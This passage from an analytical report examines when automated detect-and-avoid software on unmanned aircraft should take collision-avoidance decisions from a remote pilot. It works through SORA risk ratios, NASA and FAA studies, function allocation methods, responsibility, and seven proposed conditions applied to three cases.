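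For the air risk, the operator first finds the initial air risk class of the planned flight, from ARC-a to ARC-d, which depends on the type of airspace, the height and what lies below. The operator can then lower the class with "strategic" measures taken before the flight, such as choosing hours or places with little traffic. Whatever risk remains calls for "tactical" measures during the flight, which include detect and avoid. Annex D gives each class a maximum risk ratio for these measures:

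| Remaining class | Typical initial case | Tactical requirement | Maximum risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | Airspace where other aircraft are extremely unlikely | None | None |
| ARC-b | Uncontrolled airspace over countryside, below 500 feet | Low | 0.66 |
| ARC-c | Uncontrolled airspace over a town, below 500 feet | Medium | 0.33 |
| ARC-d | The surroundings of an airport in controlled airspace | High | 0.1 |

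The idea is that busier airspace needs better avoidance. If the expected rate of near mid-air collisions without avoidance is N, the rate with it is N multiplied by the risk ratio. A system that just meets the 0.1 limit can therefore operate at 6.6 times the N of a system that just meets the 0.66 limit, with the same remaining risk. Underhill and colleagues' objection to targets based only on the amount of traffic applies here too.

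Annex D then divides the task into five functions: detect, decide, command, execute and a feedback loop that keeps the traffic picture current. Its criteria for the low and medium requirements are concrete:

| Function | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | About 50% of aircraft in the relevant volume | About 90% |
| Decide | A documented scheme for when and how to avoid traffic | Also, the remote pilot can decide within 5 seconds of an alert |
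| Command | Link delay of at most 5 seconds | At most 3 seconds |
| Execute | Descend to about 60 feet, or to treetop height, within a minute | Climb or descend at 500 feet a minute and turn at 3 degrees a second |
| Feedback | Updates every 5 seconds, up to 10 seconds old | Updates every 3 seconds |

For the high requirement, Annex D refers to full industry standards such as RTCA's.

A short calculation relates the detection figures to the risk ratios. Suppose a system detects a share d of dangerous aircraft, successfully avoids a share s of those it detects and never induces a collision. Then

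risk ratio = 1 − d · s

At the low requirement, with d at 0.5, the system must avoid 68% of the aircraft it detects to reach 0.66. At the medium requirement, with d at 0.9, it must avoid about 74% to reach 0.33. At the medium level, the remote pilot can therefore fail in at most about a quarter of the detected encounters.

Kenny and Fern's experiment roughly illustrates this, although it used large drones and resolution advisories. Suppose every advisory that was followed prevented a collision and the rest did not. Typing a new altitude (74% followed) would then give a risk ratio of about 0.33, right on the limit. The control meant to be quicker (64%) would fail at about 0.42, and automatic action after five seconds (90%) would pass easily at 0.19. The target doesn't mention automation, but it would exclude one manual design and pass the more automated one.

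In practice SORA is less neutral about automation than its risk ratios. Its criterion for the decision step is how quickly a remote pilot can decide, so an operator whose software decides has to argue that the software does the same job. The low requirement also tolerates considerable delay. A light aircraft with a closing speed of 150 knots takes 72 seconds to cover three nautical miles, the alert distance that Annex D assumes for its feedback figures. The data can be up to 15 seconds old, and the decision and the link can take five seconds each, which leaves as little as 47 seconds. A drone that needs the full minute to descend will still be descending when the aircraft arrives. An automatic descent would save about ten seconds, which is still just short of the minute. Only fresher data, earlier detection or a drone that descends faster would provide the remaining time.

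SORA also accepts a remote pilot who keeps the drone in sight as sufficient in every air risk class. A pilot watching a nearby drone may well hear and see an approaching helicopter in time, but SORA does not require a risk ratio to demonstrate this, as it does for machines.

SORA also sets a minimum level of automation for a different function. Higher-risk flights require drones that automatically stay within their safe flight envelope, so that a single wrong input from the pilot cannot put the drone out of control. JARUS evidently saw no conflict between setting a target for the result and requiring a level of automation for one task.

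### What NASA's inventory found

Scheff's 2018 review for NASA is the broadest search for rules on automatic avoidance. Reviewers went through well over 100 regulations, standards, military documents and research papers, and found relevant material in about half. They collected 793 excerpts, kept 235 and turned these into statements of what a designer should do. Scheff used the definition of RTCA's detect-and-avoid committee, under which collision avoidance is automated when the system reacts to a resolution advisory without pilot input.

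No entry in the resulting tables sets a maximum level of automation. A EUROCONTROL requirement on warning time comes close to ruling one out, because it begins "If pilot intervention in the CA [collision avoidance] maneuver is allowed", which implies that some acceptable designs do not allow it. Other entries limit the automation's authority by calling for the designer to include or consider an override.

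Many of EUROCONTROL's other entries are performance targets based on human pilots. An automatic system has to reduce collision risk at least as much as a crew that sees and avoids. Against aircraft with transponders, it has to do at least as well as pilots who respond correctly to their resolution advisories. This is stricter than matching real crews, who often did not respond correctly in EUROCONTROL's later radar study.

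The inventory contains no cap, but this is weaker evidence that none exists than the inventory's size suggests. The reviewers looked mainly for requirements that a manufacturer could build and test against and left out general ones, so they could easily have excluded a prohibition on autonomous flight. Scheff's list of useful documents omits the FAA's 2013 roadmap and Part 107, although both bear on the pilot's authority. The older standards for autopilots and automatic landing were also written for aircraft with a crew that could switch the equipment off, so there was little reason to specify how far automation could go without a crew.

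Scheff also interviewed five companies that made sensors, control stations or avoidance systems. In 2018 they complained of too few rules, not of a cap on automation. They had found no solid performance figures to design to and called the situation "the wild west". Several had borrowed requirements from crewed aviation. Only two of the seven FAA test sites were using automated collision avoidance at the time, and none had an automatic return to course.

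### Arguments for a cap, and the replies

If hardly any rules cap automated avoidance, that may be because a cap is a bad idea or because nobody had needed one yet. At the 2018 workshop, Bill Kaliardos of the FAA and Rob Hughes of Northrop Grumman raised concerns that could support a cap: controllers need to predict what aircraft will do, designers cannot foresee every situation, and someone may deliberately disrupt the system.

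Predictability matters most while the aircraft are still well clear. A controller who is about to separate two aircraft does not want one of them to turn unannounced, as the trials at Rotterdam showed. A rule against maneuvering without a clearance would address this whether a pilot or software makes the decision, and software could request the clearance over a data link. In the last seconds before a possible collision, predictability is a reason to automate. ICAO already instructs controllers not to interfere with an aircraft once its pilot reports a resolution advisory. It then helps the controller if the aircraft follows the advisory, and automatic execution achieves this more reliably than crews do. The controller still needs to know about the maneuver, which is a reason to require an automatic report of it.

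The argument for a cap is harder to answer when it concerns unforeseen situations, because no designer can list everything that might happen and people sometimes improvise well. But a cap also applies to ordinary encounters where the software's choice is right and waiting for the pilot's approval only adds delay.

A rough calculation shows what has to be true for the trade to pay. Let p be the share of emergencies in which the automatic maneuver would be wrong, q the chance that the pilot refuses a wrong one, and m the chance that approval of a right one comes too late. Assume, generously to the pilot, that refusing a wrong maneuver always prevents the collision. Then a cap that requires approval reduces collisions only if

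p · q > (1 − p) · m

If m is 10% and pilots catch every mistake, the software would have to be wrong in more than 9% of emergencies for a cap to help. If they catch half, it would have to be wrong in more than 17%, and a system wrong that often would fail SORA's limit for the busiest airspace. The argument from unforeseen situations therefore supports a cap on poor software, which a performance target already excludes. The argument is stronger where the tests may have missed a whole type of situation, because p is then unknown.

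An attacker might disrupt unmanned aircraft by broadcasting signals from an aircraft that doesn't exist, flying a cheap drone at a delivery drone to push it off its route, or jamming the control link. A person who sees the same "near miss" at the same street corner every afternoon may suspect deliberate interference long before the software does, but can notice that pattern without approving each maneuver. In a single encounter, the pilot usually sees the same false data as the computer. A cap that requires the pilot's approval makes jamming more dangerous, because an attacker who blocks the link also disables the aircraft's collision avoidance.

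Responsibility is a different kind of reason because it does not depend on whether pilots avoid collisions better than automation. People may want a particular person to answer for a decision that could kill somebody. Requiring someone to press a button within a few seconds is a weak way to achieve this, since it can leave the blame with a person who had no real chance to judge. The Part 108 proposal makes the operator and its supervisor responsible, who choose the equipment, the routes and the number of drones per coordinator, and have time to think about them. Courts will partly decide whether that is enough after an accident, and people may be less satisfied with a company as the defendant than with a pilot.

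The EU's open category suggests a better case for a cap. A performance target works only if somebody checks that the aircraft meets it, and for a hobbyist's model aircraft that check would cost more than the flight is worth. A ban on automatic modes is cheap to enforce and does little harm while the pilot can see the aircraft. This reasoning does not apply to a large drone whose makers spend years on certification, or to a delivery fleet whose operator needs FAA approval.

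A cap on automation can also become outdated. Twelve years after the roadmap, the FAA proposed Part 108, which provides for drones with little manual control and coordinators in charge of several. If the roadmap's assumptions had been law, the FAA would have had to repeal them before proposing it. A minimum level can become outdated too, if a simpler design later turns out to be as safe.

Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 lets the FAA waive any of its regulations for certain unmanned operations, including any that set maximum or minimum levels of automation. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority*, the FAA's April 2026 notice requires applicants to show that the operation would not adversely affect safety or would be as safe as it would be under the rule. If the FAA adopted a cap and granted waivers on those terms, the cap would work much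 like a performance target, except that whoever wanted more automation would bear the burden of proof.

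## Criteria for replacing a pilot's judgment

An operator who has to prove that an automatic maneuver is acceptable needs to know what would count as proof. Researchers have long worked on a broader version of this problem, called function allocation. They list the tasks a system has to perform and decide which should be done by people and which by machines.

### Judging automation by its effect on people

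Early methods, such as Fitts's list, set out what humans do better and what machines do better. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, from Idaho National Laboratory, instead begins with whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. Designers need to divide the work between human and machine only if either answer is no. For avoiding traffic, the first answer can change during a single flight. Automation is mandatory once the radio link fails, because nobody else can act, but not when the link works and the conflict is a minute away.

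Parasuraman and colleagues split tasks into four stages, from acquiring information to acting. Their primary criteria for judging a proposed level of automation are its effects on people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Their secondary criteria include the automation's reliability, the consequences of wrong decisions and actions, and how easily the system integrates with other systems.

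Complacency is a serious risk while the aircraft are still well clear. A remote pilot who has accepted a hundred good routes may stop checking them, even though there is time to. Loss of skill is also a risk, since a pilot who never chooses a turn may choose badly when the software fails.

Both problems matter less in the last seconds, when even an alert and practiced pilot has little time to check the maneuver or take over from failed software. Reliability and the harm a wrong maneuver could do should then count for more than the primary criteria. That harm is also greater, because a wrong climb at the end can cause a collision, while a wrong turn a minute earlier usually causes a detour and annoys a controller.

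### The A7 method

The FAA's A7 study used a more detailed procedure to find the least automation that unmanned aircraft need. As the National Academies record, Ellen Bass described its five steps at the 2018 workshop:

1. Classify the ways of dividing a task between people and automation.
2. Break the work down into tasks.
3. Sort the tasks by type.
4. For each type, write a "rubric", a scale of possible divisions.
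5. Recommend a minimum division for each task.

Pankok, Bass and colleagues (2017) applied the method in a companion study, A10, *Human Factors Considerations of Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures & Control Stations*. They sorted tasks into planning, monitoring, continuous control and discrete control. Their rubric for planning has four levels: the pilot does everything, software supplies the information, software also proposes options, or software chooses an option and informs the pilot.

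Nine experts, including test pilots and instructors, then reviewed draft recommendations for taxiing, takeoff and landing. They thought remote pilots needed little more automation than pilots on board, as long as the control station received accurate information in time.

Neither study made a recommendation about automating traffic avoidance, which Pankok and colleagues left to future work.

A7 does assume that a visual observer will do the job near the runway, standing at the airport and watching the aircraft take off and land. The observer has to estimate other aircraft's paths, heights and closing speeds, recognize a likely near mid-air collision, and tell the remote pilot which way to go in time to avoid it. In A10, the observer hands responsibility for separation to the controller during the climb and takes it back during the descent.

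Applying the method to traffic avoidance would probably give two minimum levels of automation. Software that proposes options seems to be enough for remaining well clear, because the pilots in NASA's warning experiment nearly always succeeded with it when the alert came early. In the last seconds before a possible collision, the software has to choose the maneuver. Both studies also recommend an autonomous mode for a lost link, so the aircraft would need software that can choose a maneuver anyway.

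The recommendations rest on little evidence. Reviewers who receive a draft may simply agree with it, and Bass told the workshop that the method still needed evaluation. The method is also only for finding a minimum level of automation. Finding a maximum would require evidence that additional automation does harm, which the reviewers had no reason to collect.

### NASA's framework

Time plays a larger part in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, which NASA researchers Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues presented in 2022. The paper lists five possible agents: the controller, the controller's software, the remote pilot, the control station's software and the unmanned aircraft. It divides the work of keeping aircraft apart into gathering information, assessing the conflict, planning a solution and carrying it out.

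The aircraft always carries out the maneuver. The table shows who has the main authority for the other three steps.

| Situation | Conflict far ahead | Conflict closer | Conflict very close |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per aircraft, link working | Controller | Remote pilot | Aircraft |
| Several aircraft per pilot, link working | Remote pilot | Control station software | Aircraft |
| Link lost | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft |

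When each pilot flies one aircraft, authority passes from the controller to the remote pilot, and then to the aircraft itself, as the time left to avoid a collision shrinks. The controller first runs out of time to assess the conflict and radio an instruction, and later the pilot runs out of time to react.

Giving each pilot several aircraft makes these changes happen earlier. The pilot takes over the controller's job because a busy pilot may respond to instructions too slowly. This adds to the pilot's workload, so it works only if software does most of the new job. Sakakeeny and colleagues acknowledge this but leave open how much automation it would take.

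They also give no times for the boundaries between the columns. If a large aircraft gets an alert 25 seconds ahead and has to climb 400 feet, a person has about seven seconds to respond, including the delay on the link. A regulator would have to calculate the boundary separately for a slower climb, a shorter warning or a different control station.

The framework lists criteria besides time: uncertainty about the conflict, the task's complexity and the expertise it requires, and factors such as reliability, security and cost. The worked example uses only time, so it shows when a person becomes too slow but not whether the aircraft is good enough to take over.

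### When automation changes the work

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to this whole way of dividing work. The title mocks lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argued that automation changes what people do, whereas such lists imply that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They said designers should ask how people and machines will work together.

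The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard, defines automation in a way others have criticized, as a machine independently accomplishing a function "formerly carried out by a human". This definition fits detect and avoid badly because, although pilots on board used to look out for traffic, no one had the job of judging a radar track from a control station before unmanned aircraft existed.

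The objection applies only partly to Parasuraman and his co-authors, because their main test is how automation affects people. But a designer can measure workload and awareness correctly and still overlook new tasks that automation creates, such as restoring the right mode after a parallel approach, explaining an automatic climb to the controller, and deciding whether the end of an alert means the way back is clear.

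A10 provides some evidence for Dekker and Woods's view. After the experts had reviewed lists of tasks, Pankok and colleagues sent them storyboards of complete flights. The experts often confirmed the earlier recommendations, but sometimes raised points that contradicted them. One result was a stricter requirement for a display that continuously shows the aircraft's position on the airport surface.

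The objection applies more strongly to NASA's framework. Sakakeeny and colleagues use one shade of gray for every "secondary" role, whether a person helps with a task, supervises it or only watches, and they leave the differences to later research. But those roles are most of what people do once the aircraft has the authority. The framework also does not include the task of noticing that authority has just moved from the pilot to the aircraft.

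Dekker and Woods give a good reason to test the pilot, controller and software together. But their argument doesn't make a remote pilot respond faster, and it isn't a reason to make an aircraft wait for the pilot when waiting uses up the time it needs to climb. Jamieson and Skraaning agree that researchers should move from "constrained artificial situations" to the problems of real operations. A realistic test of collision avoidance has to cover the maneuver and the minutes before and after it.

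### Who answers for the maneuver

US rules give the pilot in command both responsibility and final authority, but an automatic maneuver separates the two. Sakakeeny and colleagues note that the agent with authority does not always have responsibility. They ask, but do not answer, whether the remote pilot should remain responsible for what the aircraft does.

In the NASA paper *Functional Allocation Approach for Separation Assurance for Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Chatterji, Bulusu and colleagues describe an onboard computer that acts as a "robot pilot". They say the remote pilot should be able to override its actions when they are not time-critical. An avoidance maneuver in the last seconds is time-critical, so the pilot might be unable to override it. It would then make little sense to blame the pilot for a bad climb.

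A fairer rule is to hold people responsible for what they had the information, time and power to change. Suppose an automatic climb ends in a collision. The pilot is at least partly responsible if they had left the system in the wrong mode, as is the operator if it had assigned the pilot more aircraft than one person could supervise. If the software responded badly to an encounter that the manufacturer should have tested, the manufacturer is at least partly responsible, and perhaps so is the regulator that accepted the tests.

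Sometimes nobody will have made a mistake. A system that meets a risk ratio of 0.1 still fails to prevent some near mid-air collisions, and the regulator accepted that when it set the limit. The law could still require the operator to compensate the victims without blaming anyone.

In aviation, people who act at different times already share responsibility. Chatterji and colleagues point out that an airline dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, is jointly responsible with the pilot for its safety. They also suggest that a recorder in the control station could supplement the one on the aircraft. Investigators could then compare what the pilot saw and commanded with what the aircraft received and did.

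### Seven conditions

These methods are more useful for studying the people than for testing whether the machine can detect traffic. ASSURE's *A6 Final Report* (2021) covers sensing, using tools that include fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation. A fault tree traces an unwanted event, such as a missed aircraft, back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Monte Carlo simulation repeats an encounter many times with random errors.

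Suppose a radar misses 10% of light aircraft and a camera misses 20%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 2%. But if they share a computer that is down 1% of the time, they miss about 3%. This is why EUROCONTROL, in Scheff's tables, asks for independent systems that do not fail from a common cause.

A failure that nobody notices is worse, because the pilot and the software both keep relying on the system. A navigation standard in the same tables therefore limits the rate of undetected failures in each mode of operation. ASSURE's *Guidance for Autonomous Systems* describes a project to classify how automation on unmanned aircraft can fail and to write design guidance from the results.

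Together, these sources suggest seven conditions for letting software replace a pilot's decision. The checks for the goal, predictability and responsibility are this report's own suggestions and do not come from the works cited beside them.

| Condition | Basis | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A person has too little time | Sakakeeny and colleagues, on time | Time slow pilots as well as average ones, over the real link and with the planned number of aircraft |
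| Designers can state the goal exactly | Sakakeeny and colleagues, on expertise and complexity | Ask two teams to score the same recorded encounters against the written goal, and see whether they agree |
| The sensors are adequate | *A6 Final Report* | Use fault trees and simulation, with separate results for aircraft that do not broadcast |
| Automation does measurably better than pilots | Scheff, citing EUROCONTROL's comparison with flight crews | Run the same encounters with and without waiting for the pilot, and count collisions caused as well as prevented |
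| Failures leave the aircraft safe | Parasuraman and colleagues, on reliability and cost | Cut the link, freeze a sensor and insert a false aircraft at different points in an encounter |
| Other people can predict the aircraft | Sakakeeny and colleagues, on lost-link behavior | Show controllers and pilots the start of an encounter and ask what the aircraft will do next |
| A named party is responsible | Sakakeeny and colleagues, on authority and responsibility | Before approval, trace several imagined accidents to someone who could have prevented them |

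EUROCONTROL asks an automatic system to be at least as reliable as a crew. Requiring a measured advantage is slightly stricter, which is reasonable because simulations always leave something out. The comparison also has to include the work still left to people, as Dekker and Woods would insist. If automatic avoidance prevents three near mid-air collisions but confused pilots cause four while returning to course, it has no advantage.

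Of the seven conditions, only the time condition gives a reason to take the decision away from the pilot. The other six test whether the machine and its operator are ready to take it over. A pilot may have too little time to decide even when the automation fails one of those six tests, so a shortage of time does not show that the automation is acceptable.

### Three cases

The table applies the conditions to a large unmanned aircraft in controlled airspace, a delivery drone below 400 feet, and an encounter between either one and an aircraft that broadcasts nothing.

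| Condition | Large aircraft in controlled airspace | Delivery drone below 400 feet | Other aircraft broadcasts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Only in the last seconds | Often from the first detection | Often, because detection comes late |
| Exact goal | Yes in the last seconds, partly before | Yes for traffic, harder for people and buildings below | Yes for avoiding contact, harder for right of way |
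| Adequate sensing | Good for traffic with transponders | Short range | The main doubt |
| Measured advantage | Likely, but from small experiments with remote pilots | Hard to measure against a pilot | Depends on the sensors |
| Safe failure | The pilot and controller may be able to help | An emergency landing may endanger people | A failed sensor can look like an empty sky |
| Predictability | Good for climbs and descents, less so for turns | Limited | The two aircraft cannot coordinate |
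| Responsible party | Pilot, operator and manufacturer, for different decisions | Mainly the operator and manufacturer | As for the unmanned aircraft involved |

On large unmanned aircraft, software should fly the avoidance maneuver in the last seconds, because the goal is precisely defined, the other aircraft normally has a transponder, and a remote pilot is likely to react too late. The best evidence that automation would do better comes from airline crews' poor compliance with collision avoidance instructions and from small simulator studies, so a regulator should still ask for a direct comparison with remote pilots.

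Deciding how to remain well clear fails the time condition, because the pilot usually has time to talk to the controller. The decision also depends on what the other aircraft will do next. For cases where an aircraft has left its planned route, Chatterji and colleagues describe software that predicts two paths for each of the two aircraft, one straight ahead and one back to its flight plan. It then checks all four combinations for conflicts, which catches more possible conflicts but raises more false alarms. A controller who has just given one of the pilots an instruction may know which path that aircraft will follow.

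The best maneuver may not be the most predictable one. A turn may be the best escape for an aircraft that climbs slowly, but it is the kind of maneuver that surprised the controller at Rotterdam. Predictability should come first early in the encounter, when a slightly longer detour does little harm, but preventing the collision should take priority in the last seconds. Chatterji and colleagues also want the aircraft to signal through its transponder when it has lost its link or its detect-and-avoid system, so that the controller knows to expect unusual behavior.

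The case for automation is stronger for the delivery drone because a person has little time to act. Amazon's drone detects traffic less than 20 seconds before the closest approach, and a pilot with dozens of drones may first have to work out which one needs attention. A regulator can't easily compare the automatic drone with one that a pilot steers, since the business depends on having few pilots. The fairer comparison is with two pilots looking out of their windows, and software may well do better than they do.

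The goal is hard to state exactly. Descending may be the safest way to avoid a helicopter, but not if there is a crane or a crowded playground below. Designers have to decide beforehand how much risk to people on the ground to accept in order to protect those in the helicopter. A remote pilot would face the same choice with much less time to think.

Predictability matters less here than it does for the large aircraft. The helicopter pilot probably hasn't seen the drone, so there is little reason to choose a maneuver the pilot could predict over one that avoids more collisions. Predictability is more useful between drones, because their software can be designed to assume that they all follow the same rule. But the four-aircraft simulations showed that a shared rule can help one avoidance system and hurt another.

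Two conditions conflict when the other aircraft broadcasts nothing. The sensors are poor, so they detect it too late for a person to act, but poor sensors are also a reason to distrust the software. Keeping the pilot in charge is usually not the more cautious choice, because the pilot sees the same weak radar track as the software, a few seconds later.

Waiting for a second or third detection can help tell a light aircraft from a flock of birds, but software can wait too. It can also start a gentle maneuver in the meantime, if that does not make a later escape harder. A pilot's judgment is worth the delay only when the pilot has information the software lacks, such as a warning from a controller whose radar shows the other aircraft.

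When the sensors are inadequate and nobody has better information, neither the pilot nor the software can reliably prevent a collision. The operator then has to add sensors, fly where there is less traffic or not fly. Responsibility for that decision is easy to assign, because someone at the company makes it before takeoff and has time to look at the evidence.

In A10, Pankok and colleagues expected this kind of traffic, noting that some aircraft near small airports have no broadcast equipment, transponder or radio. They still did not require the unmanned aircraft to receive broadcasts, partly because a visual observer would be watching the runway and the airspace around it. The observer has a separate view of the traffic that the remote pilot lacks, but only near the airport.
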